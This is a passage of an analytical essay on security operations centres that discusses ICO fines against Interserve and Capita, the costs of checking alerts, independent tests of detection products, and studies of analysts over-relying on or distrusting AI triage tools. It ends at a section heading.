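According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* of 2022, an employee of the construction group Interserve opened a phishing email while working from home on April 1, 2020, and installed malware. Interserve's endpoint protection removed some of the files and reported success, so the information security team did not investigate, although the attacker still had access to the computer. Two days later the attacker broke into a server, and on May 1 and 2 compromised 283 systems. The attacker then uninstalled the antivirus software and encrypted databases containing personal data on up to 113,000 current and former employees.

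Interserve in effect accepted a wrong "benign" verdict, explaining afterward that it had not investigated because the software had reported removing the malware. The ICO rejected this excuse because Interserve's own standards required it to rebuild affected systems and look for the root cause. It fined the company £4.4 million. The ICO listed seven failings, including outdated operating systems, and accepted that no single one would necessarily have justified a fine, so we can't tell how much of the sum was for the missing investigation.

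Capita, a business services company, was slow to act on a correct alert. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) dates the alert to 8:00 a.m. on March 22, 2023, within ten minutes of an employee unintentionally downloading a malicious file. Capita aimed to respond to 95 percent of alerts at this level, the second highest, within an hour, but the SOC quarantined the device 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert. The attacker took over an administrator account in just over four hours and went on to steal data about 6.7 million people.

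Opacity does not explain the delay. The alert used plain phrases such as "Credential Access," it identified the device, and the SOC had written instructions for handling it. Capita said that its SOC was dealing with far more alerts than usual. Alerts at this level had indeed doubled that month, but the SOC had been missing its target for months:

| Month | Second-highest alerts answered within an hour |
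|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26% |
| December 2022 | 23% |
| January 2023 | 19% |
| February 2023 | 29% |
| March 2023 | 25% |

The SOC often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of Capita's size. Managers had known about the SOC's performance and in January 2023 had approved a plan to improve it.

Capita denied that nothing had happened for 58 hours. It said that its software had stopped the malicious script at once, and that the SOC, which couldn't disconnect the laptop itself, had raised a ticket to have it removed. The ICO found this inconsistent with Capita's earlier answers and said that the script had still run long enough to download the attacker's tools. If Capita's account is right, the SOC passed the alert on rather than dismissing it, and the next step took more than two days. Target's staff in Bangalore had also passed on a correct alert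 without effect.

In April 2025 the ICO proposed fining Capita a total of £45 million. After considering the company's arguments and agreeing a settlement, it reduced the fines to £8 million for Capita plc and £6 million for its pensions subsidiary. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025).

In both cases, the ICO blamed the organization. It wrote that Capita's record indicated "systemic issues" such as too few staff, too little training or inefficient processes. It called Interserve's failings negligent and found that senior managers had not adequately checked whether staff followed the company's policies. One of the two employees who handled the phishing email had not had data protection training, and the ICO counted that against the company. According to Construction Management's *Interserve Group fined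 £4.4m for data breach that threatened 113,000 staff*, Interserve disputed that its staff and the company's response had been "in any way complacent," and said that the ICO's press release was inconsistent with the notice.

These outcomes only partly test the table. The ICO was enforcing duties on companies that control or process personal data, so its fines can't show whether either company blamed an analyst internally. A regulator's view that management was at fault may do little to reassure an analyst who worries about losing a job or a customer.

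The Capita case also shows that a regulator can use a company's internal target as evidence. Capita objected that its one-hour target was a deliberately ambitious internal goal, and that the ICO had exceeded its remit by commenting on it. The ICO replied that it has to consider a company's internal measures. It also looked at 16 other providers, whose published targets for similar alerts averaged just over an hour. Companies now have some reason to set looser targets, though the comparison with other providers limits how far that would help them.

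### Whether software should act without waiting

Automatic response removes the delay that hurt Capita, but it also acts on wrong verdicts. The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* disagreed about letting language models respond automatically. An analyst at a managed provider warned that automated actions are too risky. An in-house analyst thought a late response was riskier than a wrong one, saying of a locked account, "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day." Security chiefs said SOCs no longer had a choice, because they face billions of alerts a day.

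Part of this disagreement arises because people have different actions in mind. Locking one account for a night does little harm and is easy to reverse. A SOC manager in the same study worried about a model that isolates a critical server or blocks a legitimate partner's domain, which could stop a business from operating. A needless quarantine of Capita's laptop, like the locked account, would have inconvenienced one employee for a while. A SOC could therefore allow automatic action on ordinary laptops and require a person's approval for servers, without settling the general argument.

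The security chiefs' argument holds at volumes far below billions, which few single SOCs come near. At ten minutes each, even the 1,095 alerts in the running example would take 23 analysts on eight-hour shifts. But a long queue is mainly an argument for automating triage. One chief's company already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts about logins from distant places. Wrongly closing an alert hides an attack, while wrongly locking an account interrupts work, so evidence that automating one is acceptable does little to show that automating the other is.

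The choice also depends on which mistake an organization is penalized for. The ICO counted Capita's reliance on manual checks against it, whereas the Oxford interviewee who spoke about fines expected them for downtime. A SOC that serves customers under strict availability terms may reasonably be more cautious about blocking than one that mostly protects its own personal records.

A lack of automatic response can result from budget limits rather than distrust. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues about a device that detected a huge number of incidents but could not block any, because nobody had approved the budget to place it in the path of the traffic.

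### Who answers for a model's mistake

A security chief in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO [chief information security officer]? The vendor?" The same person said that customers whose files had been encrypted by ransomware would want accountability and would not care about the technology. The study's European participants disagreed about the law. One analyst was convinced there were no regulations, while an engineer thought regulations would prevent automation.

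The ICO's decisions answer part of the question for personal data. Interserve's software wrongly reported that it had removed the malware, and the ICO still fined the company. The ICO also thought that Capita's software should have raised the alert to the highest priority once it found the attacker's tools. The regulator quoted the product's advertised ability to respond quickly, but blamed Capita for not configuring it properly. Neither product clearly used machine learning, but a regulator that takes this approach has little reason to excuse a company because a model was at fault.

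The division of blame between a customer and its managed provider still depends on their contract. Capita, which sold SOC services, told the ICO that some of its client contracts set no response times. The fines also do not settle how a company should divide responsibility between an analyst and a manager.

Most participants in the language-model study wanted a person to verify a model's output before it takes effect. This makes the analyst responsible for the decision again, even if sharing it with a model makes the analyst feel less accountable. A majority also wanted models to lean toward false positives. One red teamer argued that models should over-report and leave "the final verification to humans" because mistakes can be very serious. Such a policy would build the habit of escalating everything into the software. It is reasonable if the SOC has enough people to verify the output, but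 Capita often had only one person.

Help Net Security's *Why cyber tools fail SOC teams* reports a Vectra AI survey in which 60 percent of SOC practitioners said that vendors flood them with pointless alerts to avoid responsibility for a breach, and 71 percent said that vendors must take more responsibility when they fail to stop one. Vectra AI sells a detection product and presents itself as the remedy, and the respondents were guessing at vendors' motives. The motive is plausible, because a vendor whose product raised an alert before a breach can say that it gave a warning. However, vendors also lose customers when their products are noisy, as one of Mink's interviewees pointed out.

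## When distrust of a detection is rational

Even an analyst who had no fear of blame and cared only about protecting the organization would leave many alerts unopened, because checking one leaves less time for the others. Whether an alert is worth checking depends on how often the detection is right, how much harm a check could prevent and how long the check takes. An analyst can therefore have good reason to skip alerts from an accurate detection if they take too long to check.

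### Whether one alert is worth checking

Let *p* be the precision of a type of alert, *L* the loss that a check would avoid if the alert is real, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

*L* is usually smaller than the total damage an attack could do. Checking an alert avoids little if the product has already quarantined the file or another tool would catch the attack an hour later. Analysts also miss some real attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate alerts, estimates that tier 2 analysts under time pressure recognize 85 to 90 percent of them, so a check avoids only that share of the loss on average.

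Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, put dollar figures on these quantities in *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020). They assigned $70 to an hour's check of each alert, $280 to responding to a real one, and up to $2,000 to malware that nobody caught. Catching malware at once therefore saves up to $1,720, so an alert is worth an hour's work if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of being real. The alerts in the running example have a precision of 8.7 percent, well above that threshold.

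They narrowly fail under the costs in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026). In that simulation, a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless escalation, so analysts should escalate only alerts with at least a 9.1 percent chance of being real. Neither pair of costs comes from measured losses. Two SOCs could reasonably treat the same alert in opposite ways if one protects hospital records and the other a public website.

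Checking alerts can be worthwhile even when nearly all of them are false, if each check is quick. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious Python packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that programmers download. The researchers ran it for 37 days on 584 packages that a multinational software company used in its products, with a sensitive setting that they expected to catch 90 percent of malicious packages. It raised 46 alerts, all of them false, because nobody attacked any of the packages in that time. That was 1.24 alerts a day, which the researchers estimated an engineer could review in a few minutes. The review is worth that time because it could stop malicious code from reaching the company's products.

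### More alerts than analysts can check

In the running example, checking 1,095 alerts a day at 15 minutes each takes 274 hours, or 34 analysts doing nothing else for an eight-hour shift. At $70 an hour, that costs about $19,000 a day, or roughly $200 for each of the 95 attacks found. If the average attack would do more avoidable damage than that, every alert is worth checking and the organization should hire the 34 analysts, though few organizations will.

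An understaffed SOC avoids the most loss by ranking alerts by expected loss avoided per minute of work, p × L / c, where p is the probability that the alert is real, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the minutes needed to investigate it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Alert | Chance it is real | Avoidable loss | Time to check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
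| Odd login to the server that controls all accounts | 5% | $100,000 | 30 minutes | $167 |
| Known malware on one laptop | 60% | $2,000 | 10 minutes | $120 |
| Suspicious connection, with a reason | 8.7% | $10,000 | 10 minutes | $87 |
| Suspicious connection, without a reason | 8.7% | $10,000 | 40 minutes | $22 |

The server alert comes first even though 19 out of 20 such alerts are false. An analyst who ranked alerts by precision alone would open it last. If the shift ends before anyone reaches the unexplained connections, the analysts will have left some real attacks uninvestigated, but no other order would have prevented more loss in the same hours.

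Software can shorten the list by doing a first check. The agent in *SIR-Bench* recognized 97.1 percent of real attacks and rejected 73.4 percent of false alerts. If it did as well in the running example, each day it would pass on about 92 real alerts and 266 false ones and wrongly close about three real ones. Eleven analysts could check the alerts it passed on. This estimate is optimistic, because 60 percent of the test cases were real attacks and the agent might do worse when attacks are rare.

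### What a missing reason costs

Suppose two detections both have a precision of 8.7 percent, but one comes with reasons an analyst can check in 10 minutes, and the other comes with only a verdict that takes 40 minutes to investigate.

| | Reason given | No reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Time per alert | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Alerts checked in an eight-hour shift | 48 | 12 |
| Attacks found in the shift | about 4 | about 1 |

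The unexplained detection would need a precision of about 35 percent, four times that of the explained detection, for its alerts to deserve equal priority. A SOC can therefore rationally give unexplained alerts low priority even if the model is accurate, or somewhat more accurate than the explained one.

The 40 and 10 minutes are assumptions. The gap would be smaller if analysts investigated explained alerts almost as thoroughly as unexplained ones, as Kersten's analysts did with alerts from rules they could have read. It would be larger if explanations also helped analysts choose which alerts to open. The 8.7 percent is an average, and some alerts are much more likely to be real than others. If an analyst can see that one alert rests on a known attacker's address and another only on the time of day, they can open the first one first.

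Some investigations of unexplained alerts are also inconclusive. If half are, the expected benefit of investigating falls by half while the effort stays the same. Analysts can then mistake an inconclusive investigation for proof that nothing happened.

*CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). At a government services organization, thousands of false alerts, many rated high severity, hid the alerts that CISA's team set off. Analysts dismissed one real alert as a false positive because they couldn't identify the server's owner. Not knowing the owner didn't make an attack less likely, and the server ran software for managing the organization's other computers, so a missed attack could do a lot of damage. Escalating the alert would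 have been better, but the analysts had no escalation procedures and little authority to act. At the other organization, a water utility, the security operations center isolated the first infected computers within 2 to 20 minutes.

### Four years of alerts at NCSA

Yang and colleagues studied a working SOC, using 115.6 million network alerts that NCSA's monitoring raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The average fell from about 135,000 alerts a day early in that period to about 25,000 from December 2020, after NCSA improved its rules and began blocking some sources automatically. Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onward came from successful attacks. About 7.1 million were benign triggers, 3.9 million were failed attempts and 3.4 million remained unexplained.

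Automatic blocking dealt with 45 percent of the 14.4 million, which left about 13,800 a day for a SOC of nine people. Even at one minute each, reading a day's worth would have taken 229 hours, so the team could not have read them all, whether or not they trusted the tools.

An analyst who opened these alerts at random would have had to open about 13,000, or spend more than 3,200 hours at 15 minutes each, to find one from a successful attack. But the 1,114 true alerts came from only three incidents, and 1,101 came from the November 2021 break-in. The compromised server raised 1,100 alerts within about three and a half hours, whereas the average machine raised 0.14 in four hours. An analyst who ranked machines by their number of alerts would have noticed that server quickly.

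Counting alerts would not have caught the incident in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, because it raised one alert on a day with almost 25,000. Yang and colleagues also scored each machine by how rare its types of alerts were, and the machines in all three incidents had unusually high scores. However, the researchers presented the measures that best separated these attacks from other activity, so the ranking still needs testing on new attacks.

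The alerts were still useful despite their low precision. NCSA suffered 11 successful attacks during the four years, and its network monitoring led to the discovery of seven. Account owners reported two others, and outside parties or other tools found the remaining two. Most of the attacks the monitoring missed involved stolen accounts and produced little unusual traffic.

NCSA's figures come from rules its staff could read, on an unusually open network. They show how rare true alerts can be, but they don't measure the precision of any machine-learning detection.

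### Independent tests of commercial products

In the Oak Ridge study of commercial learned detections, Bridges and colleagues sent 3,536 files through the National Cyber Range, the test network where the six Navy analysts had worked, and recorded which files four products flagged. Seventy-two percent of the files were malicious, including 403 pieces of malware that the team had made for the test, so no vendor could have seen them.

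The products had 96 to 100 percent precision in the test, but so many of the files were malicious that even a poor detector would have scored well. The last column of the table instead uses a malicious share of 1.16 percent, an estimate the team took from earlier research for its cost calculations.

| Product | Malware caught | New malware caught | Harmless files flagged | Precision at 1.16% malicious |
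|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, on each computer | 34% | 3% | 0% | at least 57% |
| Learned, on each computer | 34% | 49% | 3% | 12% |
| Learned with signatures, on the network | 55% | 40% | 6.4% | 9% |
| Learned, on the network, runs each file | 54% | 55% | 0.7% | 47% |

The signature product flagged none of the 982 harmless files, but that result is also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so the product's precision could be as low as 57 percent. The learned products may do better in practice than in the table, because the team deliberately included some harmless files that are easy to mistake for malware.

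The team estimated that the network product with the most false alerts would still cost an organization $2.18 million in its first year, compared with $2.94 million for having no detector. It was the second cheapest of the four because it was fast and caught more malware than the others. But the team assumed that someone would check every alert. On a network of 1,000 computers, the size the team used, the product would raise about 24 alerts a day, enough to occupy three analysts if each alert took an hour. The team acknowledged in a later study that many alerts would go unchecked during a rush.

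The later study, *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), tested eight products on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. The six learned products caught between 28 and 60 percent of the new malware, while the two signature products caught about 4 percent. Under the same assumption of 1.16 percent malicious files, the learned products would have a precision between 51 and 94 percent. An analyst who dismissed their alerts as usually wrong would therefore be mistaken about all six products.

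These figures may overstate how well the products work. The harmless files came from popular download sites, so the vendors had probably seen many of them, whereas an organization's own programs would be new to the vendors. The precision of the best of the six products would also drop from 94 percent to 11 percent if only 0.01 percent of files were malicious.

MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, tests products against imitations of whole attacks instead of single files. Results varied widely among the 19 vendors in its 2024 round. William Booth, who ran the tests, said of some vendors that "they had 100% detections, but their false-positive rate was also 90%," according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*. The research firm Forrester counted high- and critical-severity alerts and found that one vendor raised more than 5,000 while others raised fewer than 10.

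The 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations included a test in which all the activity was harmless. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three of the 11 vendors blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, about changes to the systems that manage logins, because it was too hard to tell an administrator's legitimate actions from an attacker's. If the testers found this hard in an environment they had built, an analyst with an unexplained alert about the same activity has good reason to hesitate.

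CrowdStrike (2025) advertised its result in that round as "100% detection, 100% protection, and zero false positives." A short test with no false positives doesn't show how many the product would produce in a year of ordinary work. The detection score is also less impressive than it sounds, because some of the techniques MITRE tests can be harmless. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the example of starting a Unix shell.

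Buyers now have fewer comparisons to rely on. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that participation in MITRE's main test fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. A MITRE executive conceded that the team may have made the test too hard. The British company SE Labs has a new testing program, whose participants include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, and expects to publish results in January 2027.

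Commercial tests have also been too easy. In April 2022 the testing company AV-Test gave 17 of 20 products a perfect protection score and put the industry average for catching new malware at 99.8 percent. No product in either Oak Ridge test caught more than 60 percent. A more useful test would report the share of alerts that are false as well as the share of attacks detected, as *StealthCup* (2025) does for seven setups of open-source and commercial intrusion detection systems. A SOC without such figures for its product is right to start out skeptical, provided it then tracks how often the product is correct.

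### Why a low opinion can outlast its cause

Analysts usually learn whether an alert was real only if they investigate it. Suppose a product's precision was 2 percent for a year and an update raises it to 20 percent. Analysts who remember the old version open five of the next 100 alerts and close the other 95 unread as false positives. On average, they find one real attack among the five, and about a third of the time they find none. They also close 19 real alerts. Unless those attacks come to light in some other way, the precision recorded in the tickets will be about 1 percent, lower than before the update.

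Too high an opinion is easier to correct, as long as the analysts keep checking, because they soon see that the alerts are false.

Unexplained alerts can distort measurements in the same way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 3.4 million alerts they could not explain may include attacks that the SOC missed. If only one in 1,000 of those alerts were for a real attack, the number of true alerts would be about four times the published figure. The vast majority of NCSA's alerts would still be false, but a few missed attacks can greatly change a precision this low.

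Precision estimates based on customer feedback can be biased by which alerts customers choose to grade. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports 80.1 percent precision for a Microsoft detection system built on generative AI, based on 1,088 alerts graded by customers in 208 organizations. Microsoft's researchers checked that no small group of customers dominated the sample, and the ten that graded the most alerts supplied 23 percent of the grades. But the researchers had no grades for alerts that nobody opened. The true precision could be lower if customers mostly graded alerts that turned out to be interesting, or higher if they mostly graded to complain. Even so, an analyst would need some evidence from their own SOC to justify assuming that the system is usually wrong.

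Analysts may also carry distrust from one kind of product to another. The Oxford interviewees complained mostly about closed signature products on networks, and those complaints are weak evidence about learned file scanners. The Oak Ridge tests partly support distrust of learned scanners, since the learned products flagged more harmless files than the signature products in both studies. So an analyst who expects more false alarms from a learned scanner than from a signature product is probably right.

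Learned products catch malware that signatures miss. In the 2023 test, three of them caught a combined 182 new malicious files that no other product caught, while the signature products caught none that the others missed. An analyst who dismisses a learned verdict because no signature product agrees would miss these files. Signature products miss about 96 percent of new malware, so their failure to flag a new file is almost no evidence that it is safe.

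A product with many false alerts may be unreliable in only one area. The network product with the most false alerts in *Beyond the Hype* wrongly flagged about 63 of 200 harmless 32-bit Windows programs, but none of the 782 other harmless files, which included documents and 64-bit programs. The false alerts also arrived later than most of its other alerts. Bridges and colleagues could not see how the product worked, so they couldn't explain this pattern and reported it to the vendor. A SOC that had kept records could still have used the pattern by doubting late alerts about 32-bit programs and acting quickly on the rest. Analysts who distrusted every alert from the product would have ignored the reliable ones too.

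### Evidence that would separate doubt from prejudice

Calibrated doubt, unlike prejudice, changes with a detection's accuracy, the damage an attack could do and the time a check takes. An outside observer could tell the two apart by looking at what analysts do in four situations.

| Situation | Calibrated doubt | Prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| One product has both precise and imprecise detections | Analysts open the precise ones more often | Analysts neglect both equally |
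| An update makes a detection more precise | Analysts begin opening more of its alerts | Nothing changes |
| An imprecise alert concerns a critical server | Analysts check it anyway | Analysts close it like the others |
| Two alerts have the same evidence and track record, but one is labeled "machine learning" | Analysts treat them alike | Analysts trust the labeled one less |

The interview studies can't show whether most analysts' distrust is rational, because they recorded opinions, not decisions. Dzindolet's experiments show that people can distrust an aid they know to be accurate, but the participants had no queue of alerts waiting.

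A SOC can test whether it is right to dismiss certain alerts by fully investigating a random sample of those it has dismissed, ideally with an analyst who doesn't know the earlier decision. Sixty alerts at 15 minutes each take 15 hours. If none of the 60 is real, the SOC can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such dismissals are mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on *c* and *L*. If stopping an attack is worth only ten times the cost of a check, dismissing these alerts is sensible, but if it is worth 1,000 times the cost, the sample is far too small to justify dismissing them.

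Sampling becomes impractical when real attacks are very rare. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 dismissed alerts is real, a SOC would have to investigate about 30,000 of them. A simulated attack like CISA's takes less work, because the testers know which alerts are real and can count how many the analysts dismiss. But it can't measure how many false alerts a product raises in normal use, so a SOC would need both kinds of test to judge whether its analysts' distrust of a product is deserved.

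## How analysts come to accept verdicts without checking

Analysts who close one product's alerts unread may accept another tool's conclusions without looking at the evidence. Psychologists call this unchecked acceptance automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Analysts in the same SOC can override some verdicts and accept others without checking because the verdicts create different amounts of work. An analyst who believes a "malicious" verdict has to gather evidence, write a report and perhaps disconnect a colleague's laptop from the network, while one who believes a "benign" verdict can close the ticket. Under time pressure, it is tempting to doubt the "malicious" verdict and accept the "benign" one, and so close both alerts without checking.

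Analysts also discover wrong "malicious" verdicts sooner than wrong "benign" ones, which can stay hidden, as one did for a month at Interserve.

### How reviews stop

A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* predicted how a team could stop checking a language model's verdicts. People use the model in daily life, find that it works and begin to trust it. They then bring it into security operations, where it also works, and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" The manager expected skipping to become a habit and the model to make more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

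The prediction applies even to diligent analysts. If the agent in *SIR-Bench* handled the 1,095 daily alerts in the running example, it would close about 737 of them, including about three real attacks. An analyst who reviewed 20 of those closures each day would find a mistake about once every 13 shifts. In one month out of five, the analyst would find none, even though the agent had wrongly closed more than 50 attack alerts. After such a month, it would seem reasonable to spend the review time on other work. But a team that has stopped reviewing won't notice if an update makes the agent worse.

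Jonas Thurner and colleagues ran the interviews between January 2025 and April 2026 with seven analysts, nine engineers, three red teamers and six managers or security chiefs from 17 organizations. All 25 had used language models. To separate predictions like the manager's from experience, the interviewer recorded whether each claim came from use and asked when it was unclear.

Participants rated five risks of using language models in a SOC: over-reliance, invented information, bias, declining performance over time and data leaks. They rated over-reliance highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss attacks. A security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, and they acknowledge that discussing well-known risks may have made those risks seem more important.

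The strongest evidence from participants' own experience is that a few admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. Others may have done the same without saying so, since the researchers warn that participants could have overstated how carefully they check. The gradual drift toward accepting verdicts without checking was a prediction, as was one analyst's warning that people would lose their skills, just as many have lost the ability to read a paper map.

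The participants blamed over-reliance mostly on people and working conditions. Thurner's team grouped their explanations into seven factors.

| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarization | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalization | As trust grows, behavior drifts toward uncritical acceptance |
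| Time pressure | Busy analysts take the output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired analysts have less energy for critical evaluation |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts who share a decision with an AI system feel less accountable |

Nobody measured these factors, and the list leaves out the simplest explanation, that a tool is usually right. The expertise factor also creates a practical problem, because some participants thought only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models help junior staff the most.

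### Analysts given wrong verdicts on purpose

The Microsoft trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* directly tested whether analysts follow a wrong verdict. The company's AI agent had classified all 93 emails in the test collection correctly, so James Bono, who ran the trial, had to plant mistakes. Bono relabeled malicious emails as harmless, with a generic justification that suited the email, and relabeled some harmless emails as malicious. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one mistake of each kind.

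The 56 analysts in one group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80 percent of its "malicious" verdicts and about 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The 52 analysts in the control group saw no verdicts.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts correct, verdict shown | Analysts correct, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
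| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant. Analysts who saw such a verdict agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a queue with 19 correct "harmless" verdicts and one wrong one, the extra agreement produced about four more correct decisions on harmless emails and 0.29 more missed attacks. Showing the verdicts was therefore worthwhile unless a missed phishing email costs more than about 14 times as much as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation assumed a ratio of ten, so a modestly higher ratio could reverse the conclusion.

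Seeing the verdicts may not explain the whole effect. Analysts who saw them also had the suspected phishing emails at the front of the queue, so the mislabeled attack came later, among mostly harmless messages. A third group of 59 had the same order without the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how often they missed that attack. Everyone was using the agent for the first time, so the trial didn't measure habits that form over months.

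Bono concludes that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without checking, and the results support this. Bono also argues that the agent should close emails it judges harmless, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and gain little by reviewing them. This is less convincing, because analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54 percent of the planted attacks, and those who saw no verdict caught 83 percent. The results support hiding the verdict from the reviewer at least as strongly.

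Hiding the verdict would take time. Analysts in the control group spent about 57 minutes on 25 emails (the paper labels its timings as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes). They also called about a third of the harmless emails malicious, which would create more work for someone else.

### An assistant in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives a longer record of how analysts use an AI tool on real alerts. Two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The research team built an AI agent, the Companion, to do the routine parts of an investigation. Given a ticket, it looks up outside addresses in reputation services, searches the SIEM for the computer involved, identifies the computer's owner and drafts a report. It cannot change anything in the SOC's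 systems, and an analyst still closes the ticket.

For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. Six analysts used it on the study's 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those.

The final reports reused some or all of the Companion's text in 98 tickets, or 91 percent. Analysts were less willing to adopt its judgment, keeping its verdict in 67 percent of tickets and its recommended action in 69 percent. The paper's counts imply the following pattern:

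| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Some of the changes clearly drew on local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 tickets changed from uncertain to benign involved the same sign of a tunneling service, which is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Among the seven changed from malicious to benign, the researchers found one clear Companion error and six judgment calls.

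The researchers take these changes as evidence that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly. However, 34 of the 36 changes were to a less serious verdict, and nobody changed a benign verdict. All 38 benign verdicts may have been right, since most alerts in this SOC are harmless. But a wrong one would let an attack continue, and the study has no independent check that could have revealed it. The high reuse rate shows that analysts found the drafts useful, but not that their trust was warranted. The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets as a check.

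### Screenshots and editable instructions

Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in its first four weeks. They were used to attaching screenshots from services such as VirusTotal to their reports, while the Companion gave the same results as text. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. On May 28 the researchers changed the Companion to attach a screenshot of the web page behind each lookup. Analysts then used it on 105 tickets in about two months, and in 90 percent of those they kept at least some of its screenshots.

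The analysts had good reason to care about the images. Separate software captured them, so the language model couldn't make them up as it could a sentence about a lookup. The researchers don't treat this as a controlled comparison because there were only three earlier tickets, and analysts may have come to like the Companion for other reasons too.

A screenshot proves that a lookup returned a certain result, but not that the lookup was relevant. In one ticket, the alert's reference notes linked to a known malware file as background. The Companion looked up the file and reported it as if it had been found on the computer, although nothing connected the two. A genuine screenshot of the lookup would only have made the report look better supported. In another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

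Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, for instance to change the order of the steps or the layout of the report. The researchers scored how closely each final report matched the draft, on a scale where a report written from scratch gets about 50 percent. The median was 98.2 percent when analysts had written their own instructions and 69.8 percent with the original ones. A new default that changed only the layout reached 94.2 percent, so much of the gain probably came from giving analysts the layout they wanted. Analysts who wrote their own instructions may also have liked the tool more to begin with.

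The estimated time savings of 30 to 50 percent apply to the three heaviest users and depend largely on their own estimates. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion and remembered taking 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine ticket by hand and about the same as the estimate for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, so they may understate the savings. But analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked easy ones.

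One analyst said toward the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The Companion was an unofficial research tool that analysts used at their own risk. The researchers think this encouraged caution, but they don't know whether the caution would last if management approved the tool.

### Whether explanations prevent over-reliance

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research outside security in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. The Companion's screenshots fit the second case because an analyst can inspect them in seconds. The explanations for the wrong verdicts in Microsoft's trial were fluent summaries instead, and nearly half the analysts accepted a planted "harmless" verdict.

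Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. They report in the abstract that participants consistently accepted explained outputs, even when they were less accurate, if the explanations seemed relevant and gave evidence. If true, this would be worrying, because a vendor could win analysts' trust by improving the explanations rather than the detections.

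The paper gives little support for that claim. Its closest evidence is one analyst's remark that extra information that is "60%" accurate could still save time about 60 percent of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the verdicts and record which ones participants accepted. The remark is reasonable if analysts can learn to recognize the 40 percent that is wrong. But they can learn that only by checking, and a good explanation makes checking seem less necessary.

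The interviews are better evidence of what analysts want from an explanation. Analysts wanted to see the indicators behind an alert and the next steps more than details about the model. Several said they skip long explanations during triage, so a short explanation may be the only one they read.

Hahn and colleagues found more caution when they built language-model tools with the staff of a company's SOC. Analysts treated the output as a hypothesis. Before adopting it, they considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave consistent results and whether checking it took more time than the tool saved.

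Analysts in that study were probably more cautious because the tools' mistakes were often easy to see. The tools mostly wrote database queries, incident summaries and emails, and an analyst who runs a bad query often sees at once that it is wrong. The early versions also produced generic or invented values, so analysts saw mistakes from the start. An analyst who receives a wrong "benign" verdict gets no such warning. One new recruit was already starting investigations with the incident-analysis tool "to get an approach," and an analyst who does that may look mainly for evidence that fits the tool's suggestion.

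### Alerts that software closes without a person

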